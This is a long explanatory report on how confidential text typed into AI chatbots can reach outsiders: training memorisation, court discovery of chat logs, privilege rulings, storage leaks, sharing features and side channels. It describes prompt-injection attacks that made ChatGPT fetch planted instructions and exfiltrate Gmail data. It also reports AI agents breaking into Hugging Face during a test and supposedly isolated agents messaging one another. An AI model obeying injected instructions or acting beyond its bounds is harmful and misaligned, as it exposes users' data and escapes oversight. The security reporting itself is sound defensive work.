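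A popular novel is close to the worst case for memorisation because many copies and quotations of it exist online, whereas a company's contract might appear in the training data once. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested rarer text by inserting passages into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters and varying the number of copies. Models memorised a given passage less when the rest of the training data was larger, and they could forget a passage that appeared only early in training.

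Those findings are less reassuring about chats than about web pages, because OpenAI used conversations in fine-tuning, which comes after pre-training and involves much less text. Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, showed that models can also reproduce material from fine-tuning. They gave open-weight models, which anyone can download, only the marker that opens a user's turn, and many of the outputs closely resembled fine-tuning examples. They estimated that counting only near-identical wording would have missed at least nine in ten of the matches. The experiment used models whose training data was available for comparison, so it does not give a rate for ChatGPT or Claude.

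If a secret enters a model's weights, deleting the stored chat will not remove it. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that making a model unlearn specific information was not currently feasible. For personal data, it blocks the details from appearing in answers and filters them out of future training, if it can verify who they are about. A firm asking for the same treatment would have to disclose the secret again to have it blocked.

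### Could a rival simply ask?

Many firms fear that an employee will paste a bid price into a chatbot and a competitor will later get it by asking the chatbot. For this to happen, the provider must train on the conversation, filtering must not remove the price, and the model must memorise it. The competitor must then find a prompt that makes the model output the price, and recognise that it is correct.

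A competitor who extracted confidential data from a model would struggle to recognise it. About two thirds of the candidate passages that Carlini and colleagues examined turned out not to be memorised, but they could check them against web pages and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. A competitor would have nothing comparable to check against. Language models readily invent plausible figures, so someone who asks for a bid price 1,000 times may receive hundreds of different numbers with no way to tell which, if any, is real. An access key is riskier because an attacker can test whether it works.

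There is no confirmed public case of a competitor obtaining a firm's secret from a model trained on an employee's chat. Such a leak would be hard to detect, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that it has never happened. The stored copy of the chat is a much easier target than the model, because anyone who reads it gets the exact words and their context.

Amazon is the usual example. In January 2023, Kim reported in Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* that a company lawyer had warned staff on an internal messaging channel that their inputs might become training data. The lawyer also mentioned having already seen output that "closely matches existing material".

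The warning was sensible, but it is poor evidence of a leak. ChatGPT had been public for less than eight weeks when the report appeared, and most of its training text dated from 2021 or earlier. OpenAI updated the model during those weeks, so text from an employee's prompt could conceivably have appeared in another user's answer. But nobody published the matching passages or showed that they were secret. Amazon's code and interview questions resemble much public material, so a model trained on public programming sites could produce similar answers without being trained on any Amazon document.

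### Regulators' cases

The Canadian investigation, which ended in May 2026, dealt most directly with training on chats. The four privacy authorities accepted that using conversations to improve ChatGPT served a legitimate purpose. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia authorities found that OpenAI should have obtained users' express consent, partly because many people would not have expected human trainers to read their chats. Quebec's authority found that OpenAI should have kept chats out of training by default.

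OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings but made several commitments. It agreed that within three months, people using ChatGPT without an account would see a warning before their first prompt that OpenAI might review their chats and train on them. The federal authority declared the matter conditionally resolved. Quebec's authority left the consent and retention issues unresolved, and those of Alberta and British Columbia still objected to OpenAI's use of personal data from the web without consent.

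Italy's data protection authority acted earlier. It began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023 and later fined OpenAI €15 million for, among other things, training without an adequate legal basis (Lewis Silkin, 2025). It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, having suspended it a year earlier. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled decision Europe's only final enforcement decision of its kind.

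OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini called the result a landmark in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). According to PPC Land, the court decided only a point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The judgment therefore leaves open whether training on users' chats is lawful.

European users may also be able to argue that OpenAI must tell them about the contractors who review chats, even if it removes usernames first. Constantin points to a September 2025 decision in which the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify them.

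The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The inquiry covers much more than stored chats, and the subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law.

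The Canadian and Italian cases concerned personal information, so they did not cover most trade secrets. The FTC's powers could reach further. In a January 2024 post, *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to models against breaking promises about customers' data, including promises not to use it secretly for training. The staff noted that the FTC had made companies delete models built on unlawfully obtained data.

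## How courts and governments obtain stored conversations

Chatbot conversations are documents, and a court can order whoever holds them to hand them over. For the mining company's chat about its supply contract, the holder could be the employee, the employer or the provider.

### Legal routes in the United States

A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, including any it would normally delete. If a supplier threatens to sue and the company lets its chat tool keep deleting conversations every 90 days, a judge may penalise the company for the missing conversations. The harshest penalties require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

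Once a case begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The demands must be proportionate to the needs of the case. A party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", so if a firm has the right to retrieve its employees' chats from OpenAI, it generally can't withhold them just because OpenAI stores them.

An opponent can also send a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, to a provider that is not involved in the dispute. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops email and storage companies from giving private litigants the contents of customers' messages, but how far it covers chatbots is unsettled.

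Police and prosecutors can get a search warrant from a judge, who may also temporarily forbid the provider to tell the customer. The Washington Post has described a growing number of Americans whose private chatbot conversations became public in court, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

### The CLOUD Act and data stored abroad

In 2013, US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. In 2018, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control in response to a valid warrant or order, wherever they store it.

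US prosecutors can still demand a Chilean copper company's prompts from an American provider if the company chooses a European storage region. The provider can object that the demand conflicts with foreign law, but the CLOUD Act's special procedure for such objections is limited. It applies only when the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and when the conflict is with the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, which also let British and Australian investigators send demands directly to American providers.

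The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, restricts transfers of personal data in response to a foreign court's order unless an international agreement supports the order. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data where that access would break European law. This protection could cover assay results, which the GDPR usually does not. A provider facing conflicting foreign and European requirements has to decide which law to risk breaking, and its customer has little say in the decision.

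The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations, so a competitor can't use it to get a rival's bid. Outsiders are more likely to obtain most firms' chats through a civil lawsuit.

### The order to stop deleting

The largest known dispute over stored conversations arose in the news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers to measure how often it had reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising discovery, refused to make OpenAI keep everything and asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete.

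By May OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve output logs without a court order. *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed it on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later Wang declined to reconsider.

OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that it was permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If that inference is right, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying.

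The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* by Lightcap (2025), then OpenAI's chief operating officer. Team was a product for businesses, so the order applied to some firms that had paid for company accounts. The court did not confirm that ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt until a hearing on 27 May, two weeks after the order.

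OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, add that OpenAI continued to preserve data from certain accounts, which the parties identified by internet domain. In October, Lightcap wrote that OpenAI was still storing some user data from April to September 2025 and would not give it to the Times or the court "at this time".

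### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also asked for conversations OpenAI had never deleted. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI assumed both sides would search this sample for relevant chats, but in October 2025 the publishers demanded the entire sample.

In its brief to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that almost none of the sample mattered to the case. It cited an estimate by the publishers and their expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, had a specific connection to the publishers' claims. OpenAI proposed to find these with search terms and by matching sequences of words against the articles. It suggested that for the remaining chats, the parties could study descriptive labels instead of reading the text.

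OpenAI's privacy argument matters most to companies. The de-identification software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone. OpenAI gave trading strategies as an example. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its reporters' and staff's chat logs. The users whose chats were at stake had no chance to object.

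Wang found the chats that reproduced articles relevant to the publishers' claims, and the rest of the sample relevant to OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT makes fair use of copyrighted work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three privacy safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, their de-identification, and a protective order restricting how the parties could use evidence.

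Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, writing that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. If a firm's bid price were in the sample, the firm would depend almost entirely on the protective order to keep it confidential.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

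### Redactions and the request for sanctions

In a July 2026 motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they became "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Particle News' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a brief summary and not a strong source, describes billions of redactions that hid newspapers' names and bylines. The logs could be too heavily redacted and still contain private details, as OpenAI warned, because a filter can easily delete "New York Times" and leave a trading strategy intact.

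Besides objecting to redactions in the motion, News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of replacing millions of the logs they had chosen, deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and continuing to delete some after the May 2025 order. OpenAI has to unpack compressed logs before it can search their text. The publishers also say that OpenAI had already searched its data for their content while telling the court that it lacked the tools to do so. This allegation relates to the collection of 78 million chats that OpenAI supposedly held.

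They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work. They also want her to tell the jury this and make OpenAI pay their costs. These penalties could decide much of the case without proof of how often ChatGPT copied an article.

OpenAI has raised roughly this objection. In August it called the publishers' sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case" and accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that they had based the motion on routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). No decision had become public by early December 2026.

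### Whose text OpenAI kept and who could read it

If the mining company's buyer had pasted the supply contract into a personal ChatGPT Plus account in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same afternoon, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased it within 30 days. Because of the order, OpenAI would instead have kept the contract in a store that only a few legal and security staff could access. If the buyer was in London, the October agreement would later have ended OpenAI's obligation to keep it.

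The publishers would not have received this chat. Their sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The sample could have included a chat that the buyer had left in the account, but the chance for any single conversation was at most about 1 in 500, because at least 10 billion logs were stored.

The publishers' lawyers and experts could read the sample, and Wang also ordered OpenAI to give it to the authors suing in a related class action. The protective order limited how any of them could use it. The newspapers told the court that their lawyers had worked under its confidentiality rules for two years and had given OpenAI "zero cause for concern", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. OpenAI replied that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages,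 even under a protective order.

A protective order is a serious restraint because lawyers who violate it risk sanctions and their careers. But it can't keep hackers out of a law firm's computers, and each production creates another copy to protect.

### Can a firm keep its chats from an opponent?

US law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared because of expected litigation, so that opponents can't read each other's preparations. In 2026, judges began deciding how both apply to chatbots.

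In *United States v. Heppner*, the court ruled against the user. Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he had used Claude, without his lawyers' direction, to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searched his home under a warrant and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. The agents didn't need Anthropic's copies, so it made no difference how long Anthropic kept them.

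Rakoff (2026), in *Memorandum*, rejected Heppner's claim of privilege mainly because Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the chats were not confidential, since Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers, which Rakoff thought a closer question. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. They had not, and sending a document to a lawyer afterwards does not make it privileged.

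The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither requested the documents nor put their own strategy into them. In a footnote that may matter more to companies, Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any privilege in the information from his lawyers that he typed in, because he had shared it with Anthropic. On this reasoning, an employee who pastes the general counsel's memo into a consumer chatbot could lose the privilege in the memo itself.

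Several judges have taken a different view of work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan on the day Rakoff announced his ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to make a woman without a lawyer produce material from her use of ChatGPT in her employment case. Chatbots "are tools, not persons", he wrote, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. A party waives work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands, and Patti did not think using ChatGPT did either.

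A Colorado court adopted similar reasoning in *Morgan v. V2X* in March, but ordered the plaintiff to name any AI service he had used for confidential information. It also barred the parties from putting confidential evidence into consumer AI tools unless a contract prohibits the provider from training on it or disclosing it.

*Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* is closer to an ordinary corporate dispute, because the company using ChatGPT had lawyers. In *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report that Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court protected the company's conversations as work product in June. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", so it applies even if no lawyer requested the material. Dorfman still ordered the company to produce pages that were not work product and to identify every discovery document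 it had shared with ChatGPT.

A day later, in *Assini v. Hayward*, New York Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed a subpoena sent directly to OpenAI for an opponent's entire ChatGPT account. She compared using ChatGPT to storing files in the cloud, where files stay protected even though the provider can technically access them, and found it reasonable for users to expect some privacy.

A Florida ruling of October 2026, *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*, suggests where the law may settle. The court accepted that work-product protection can cover AI chats that no lawyer requested, but refused to protect a party's chats as a group. According to the law firm Crowell (2026), the party has to show that it prepared each document for litigation.

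Expert witnesses' use of AI creates a separate risk. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose which documents she reviewed were part of the basis for her opinions, and therefore subject to disclosure. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the lone outlier and attribute most of the conflict to its unusual facts. That seems right for work product. But the rulings in favor of users concern work product and largely do not address Rakoff's main point about attorney-client privilege, that a chatbot is not a lawyer. An enterprise contract that forbids training and disclosure would weaken his finding on confidentiality but would not answer that point. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he did not decide whether a non-public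 tool, or use at a lawyer's direction, would change the result.

Most company chats don't raise these questions, because the employees writing them aren't consulting a lawyer or preparing for a lawsuit. For example, a buyer might ask about termination clauses to plan next year's purchasing. If the supplier later sues and the chat is relevant, the firm will probably have to hand it over.

### Does sending a secret to a provider endanger it?

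A firm can sue someone who steals a trade secret only if the information legally qualifies as one. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar test. Judges consider what a sensible firm would do given the value of the secret and the cost of guarding it, so the measures don't have to be perfect.

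A company can normally share a secret with a supplier without losing legal protection for it, because the supplier has a duty to keep it confidential. Companies send confidential drawings to contractors and store files with cloud companies on this basis. An enterprise AI contract with that duty should work the same way, but a promise not to train on the text does not by itself create the duty. A careful firm would also check that the duty covers the provider's own suppliers and continues after the contract ends.

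A consumer account is riskier for trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court stated that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it. A defendant could argue that entering a secret into a consumer account was such a disclosure, citing terms that permit training and human review, and Rakoff's finding that such chats were not confidential.

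The owner would have two decent replies. The information may still be unknown to the industry, since competitors learn nothing from one stored chat among billions. And if an employee broke a clear rule, the owner can argue that its measures were reasonable even though they failed once. The second argument is much weaker for a firm that knew its geologists were pasting drilling results into personal accounts and did nothing.

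None of the 2026 rulings on privilege and work product decided a trade-secret claim, and no US appeals court appears to have settled whether a firm loses trade-secret protection by using an enterprise or a consumer account. *Warner* and *Assini* help trade-secret owners only a little, because the judges considered whether an opponent was likely to see the text, while trade-secret protection also depends on what the recipient promised. The condition in *Morgan* is a closer guide because it requires a contract that stops the provider from training on the material or disclosing it. A firm that sues a departing engineer for taking its ore-body model should expect the engineer's lawyers to ask which chatbots its other staff used, and under what terms.

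## Leaks from chat products and their storage

Outsiders can also obtain conversations without legal process when a chat product or its storage fails. In most public cases, a researcher or user showed that strangers could have read the conversations. Proof that someone stole them is much rarer, partly because it usually depends on access logs that only the company holds.

### Separation between users

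A chat service handles many customers on the same machines, so its software has to match each piece of data to the right account. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT failed to do this, and some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. Users posted screenshots, and OpenAI took the service offline.

According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the fault was in an open-source program that ChatGPT's servers used to communicate with a cache, a fast temporary store of user information. It worked like this:

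1. The server asked the cache for one user's data over a connection that many requests shared.
2. The request was cancelled after the server had sent it but before the server had collected the reply.
3. The connection returned to the shared pool with the reply still waiting in it.
4. The server reused the connection for a second user and picked up the first user's data.

Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, and the second user got an error. Occasionally it matched what the server expected, and the page displayed it without an error. The problem became noticeable at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI made a change that caused far more cancellations.

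Besides conversation titles, users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. That message is often the most sensitive for a firm, because employees often paste documents into it. The bug may also have revealed names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI thought that very few people's data had reached someone else, though it could not rule out some cases before that day. ChatGPT Enterprise launched in August 2023, after the bug, so any exposed company text came from other types of account. The bug was of little use to thieves because they could not choose whose data would appear.

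On 8 September 2026, the security company Check Point published details of a flaw that was more dangerous because an attacker could aim it at a particular person. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that cannot contact the internet or each other. The code often needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from a shared internal store. A container could also attach text to a file in this store, and a container belonging to another account could read it, which created what Check Point called a "shared clipboard" (Divya, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*).

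The attacker needed the victim's own ChatGPT session to copy data into storage that both accounts could reach. Check Point did this with prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The victim opened a conversation the attacker had shared, or a custom version of ChatGPT the attacker had built, and asked an ordinary question. ChatGPT answered it normally, but in the same turn it also fetched the attacker's instructions from the storage, searched the victim's connected Gmail account and left the results for the attacker's account to collect. The only sign was a label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mail.

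Check Point demonstrated the attack on Gmail, but the damage depended on which services the victim had connected. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* lists Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub among the other possible targets, and the attacker could always access the chat itself. Published reports do not distinguish between personal and business accounts. However, Teams and GitHub are mostly work tools, so an employee who had connected them could have exposed far more than a chat history.

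OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the store (medianet, *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt*, 2026). The channel was already gone when Check Point finished its report, according to Ofonagoro's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (2026). How long it had been open is not public.

Security Arsenal's *ChatGPT Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Gmail Data to Attacker Account* (2026), a security vendor's guide, found no reports of real-world abuse of the flaw at publication. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have had little to notice and the stolen text never had to leave OpenAI's systems.

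Check Point told medianet that the flaw and the later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, originated in the same internal service. OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, and the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. If Check Point is right, the weakness had consequences outside its own demonstration, but they involved test agents. Nothing published shows that anyone used the flaw to take a ChatGPT customer's mail.

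Check Point Research had found another flaw in the same feature six months earlier. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden path from the code environment to the public internet, through which a single malicious prompt could send out a user's messages and uploaded files.

### Open storage

Companies sometimes leave a database or an online folder open to anyone who finds its address. A single mistake of this kind can expose every customer's data.

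The cloud security company Wiz found such a database in January 2025 at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become popular. Wiz's researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses and checked them for open network ports, or numbered entry points. Two unusual ports led to a database that required no password, so anyone could run commands on it from a web browser. The researchers listed its tables and found one called "log_stream".

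The table held over a million log entries, including chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. These were operational logs, so users may well not have known that this copy of their conversations existed. Wiz did not rule out that an intruder could also have read passwords and other files from the server, but its researchers did not test this because they chose to look only at the data in front of them.

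The logs went back to 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz announced its discovery on 29 January, but nobody has established when the database became public. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that Wiz struggled to find a contact and wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour without replying.

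Calcalistech's *Wiz uncovers major DeepSeek data exposure* quotes Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, as saying the database was so easy to find that "we believe we're not the only ones who found it". His guess is sensible but is not evidence of theft, and the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) treats it as unclear whether anyone took the data. Wiz did not say how many of the chats came from businesses. The API keys suggest that some software developers were affected. A thief could use a stolen key to run up charges or pose as the customer even after DeepSeek had closed the database.

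In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a router for models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left a much larger collection, 17.6 million files, in a publicly accessible storage bucket, an online folder rented from Microsoft's cloud. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) gives the total as 22.72 terabytes. All but about 0.4 terabytes was images, video and audio, so the total is a poor measure of how much confidential writing the bucket held.

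The bucket contained more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers, timestamps and the name of the model used. About 26,000 compressed files held conversation summaries and the documents users had attached. Some users had typed in home addresses and dates of birth.

In the open bucket, Cybernews found conversations from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot and documents that people appeared to have uploaded for private analysis. 302.ai took the files offline after the researchers contacted it. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no sign that criminals had accessed or downloaded anything, but they did not establish how long the bucket had been open.

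None of the model makers suffered a breach. If the mining company's buyer had sent the supply contract to Claude through 302.ai, the contract could have remained in the bucket even if Anthropic had deleted its own copy on schedule or never stored one.

WotNot, which sells chatbot-building software to businesses, left 346,381 files, including passports, medical records and CVs, open in a cloud storage bucket in 2024. Researchers discovered them in late August, but the company did not fix the problem until November, according to SC Media's *Over 346K files exposed by WotNot's misconfigured cloud database*. WotNot said it had changed the bucket's access rules for a particular purpose and failed to check the result. It added that enterprise customers get private instances, and Malwarebytes infers in *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* that the exposed files came from customers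 on the free plan.

The second case, a phone app called Chat & Ask AI, involved far more conversations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes how an independent researcher known as Harry found that almost anyone could register as an authorised user of the app's database, which held 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He copied about a million messages for analysis to document the flaw.

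The app's maker, Codeway, reportedly fixed the error within hours of Harry's report on 20 January 2026. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* notes that the database may have been open long before that. Harry also found the same weakness in 103 of 200 other iPhone apps he tested. Chat & Ask AI is a consumer product, but an employee whose firm blocks ChatGPT might well install a similar app.

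### Sharing features

In 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results without a break-in. Users had clicked "Share", which copies a conversation to a web page that anyone with the link can open without logging in.

A link to a shared chat contains a long random identifier, so strangers can't realistically guess it. But search engines follow links from page to page, so if somebody posts the address on a forum or public website, a search engine can find the conversation and index it. A site can prevent this by marking the page with an instruction not to index it. ChatGPT's sharing menu had a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a smaller note about web searches, and ticking the box allowed search engines to list the page.

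Fast Company reported on 30 July 2025 that a simple Google search found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. Within about a day, OpenAI removed the option that let users make shared chats searchable and asked search engines to drop the pages. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that had created too many opportunities for people to share things by accident.

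By then others had made copies, which are not affected when a page is removed from Google. Cox (2025), in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, described a researcher's collection that included discussions of confidential contracts and what appeared to be the text of non-disclosure agreements.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a worse version of the same problem. Forbes (2025), in *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds of Thousands of Grok Chatbot Conversations*, counted more than 370,000 conversations in search results. Clicking Grok's share button made the page available to search engines without warning the user, whereas ChatGPT's users had at least ticked a box, even if many misunderstood it. Some Grok pages also contained uploaded spreadsheets and documents.

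It is unclear how long most of these pages were searchable. ChatGPT business accounts were probably less exposed, because OpenAI ordinarily limited links from company workspaces to their members. The contracts in the researcher's collection more likely came from employees using personal accounts. Strangers certainly read and copied the pages, though "theft" is an awkward word for this because the pages were public.

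A shared link can also endanger the person who opens it. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Parameter found that attackers could use a malicious ChatGPT conversation to take over the account of any signed-in user who clicked on it (Goyal, 2026, *Do the Math*). The attack combined a small web page inside the conversation with an interactive graph.

ChatGPT ran the small web page in a restricted frame that could not read anything around it. But the graph loaded a mathematics program that accepted messages from any frame without checking the sender. The malicious page used such a message to insert a new, unrestricted frame into ChatGPT's main page. ChatGPT still blocked scripts from unknown websites, so the attacker routed the script through YouTube, which was on the approved list. Willison (2026) explains in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* that a YouTube address could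 be made to return code the attacker chose.

That code ran with the victim's permissions. Parameter confirmed that it could list the victim's private conversations, open one and send its contents to an outside server. According to O'Shei (2026), in *ChatGPT share links bypassed sandboxes through math embeds*, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October, two days after learning of it. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought a bit low for such a serious flaw. The attack needed only a signed-in browser, so it would plausibly have worked on an employee's company account too. There is no public report that an attacker used it to take conversations.

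### Timing and packet sizes

Encryption hides the words sent between an employee and a provider, but not the size or timing of the data packets that carry them. An eavesdropper can sometimes use these indirect clues, which security researchers call a side channel, to learn what a conversation is about.

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If every packet carries one token and a fixed amount *h* of other data, then a packet of size *cᵢ* reveals the token's length:

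*ℓᵢ* = *cᵢ* − *h*.

Someone intercepting the encrypted traffic can reduce a chatbot's answer to a list of word lengths, such as 3, 8, 5, 2, 11. The longer the list, the fewer sensible sentences fit it, particularly as chatbots reuse so many phrases. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to infer the words from their lengths. They reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and correctly inferred the topic of 55%. Several providers then began adding random padding or sending tokens in groups to hide the lengths.

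Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that packet sizes and timing could still reveal a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 ways, mixed these questions with more than 11,000 unrelated ones, and trained software to identify the money laundering questions from the recorded traffic. For many models, the software scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic) with recall (the share of relevant conversations that are flagged).

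A high score can still be useless if the topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the eavesdropper gets about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results of a much stricter threshold when one conversation in 10,000 is relevant. They estimated that, for many of the models, every flagged conversation would be a correct match, but the software would find only 5% to 20% of the relevant ones.

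The eavesdropper must be on the network path, such as at an internet provider or on the same hotel Wi-Fi, and must choose in advance which topic to look for. They could infer that a mining executive was asking about hostile takeovers, but they wouldn't learn the target or the price. An enterprise contract doesn't prevent this by itself, because the attack uses the traffic, not anything the provider stores.

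After the researchers warned them, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed response, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft said its change reduced the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk, but in the paper's tests of padding, grouping tokens and inserting fake packets, none of these defences stopped the attack completely. There are no confirmed cases of anyone using the attack outside research.

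Prompt caching can also leak information through response times, because a request that begins with text already in the cache gets a faster reply. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether response times at 17 API providers could reveal that another customer had sent a prompt with the same beginning. They sent a prompt several times from one account, sent one with the same beginning from another, and compared the response times with those for new random prompts. They counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests. They found that eight providers cached prompts, and that seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a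 cache between customers for at least one model. At OpenAI this was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for document searches.

Meeting the significance threshold shows that the caches were shared, but it doesn't show that an attacker could reliably guess a secret. Nobody can guess a 10,000-word contract from nothing. A rival who already had the firm's standard tender template could try different prices, but the cache often works on blocks of text, so the rival would also need to guess everything else in the block. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating it will be fast whether or not the victim ever sent the same text.

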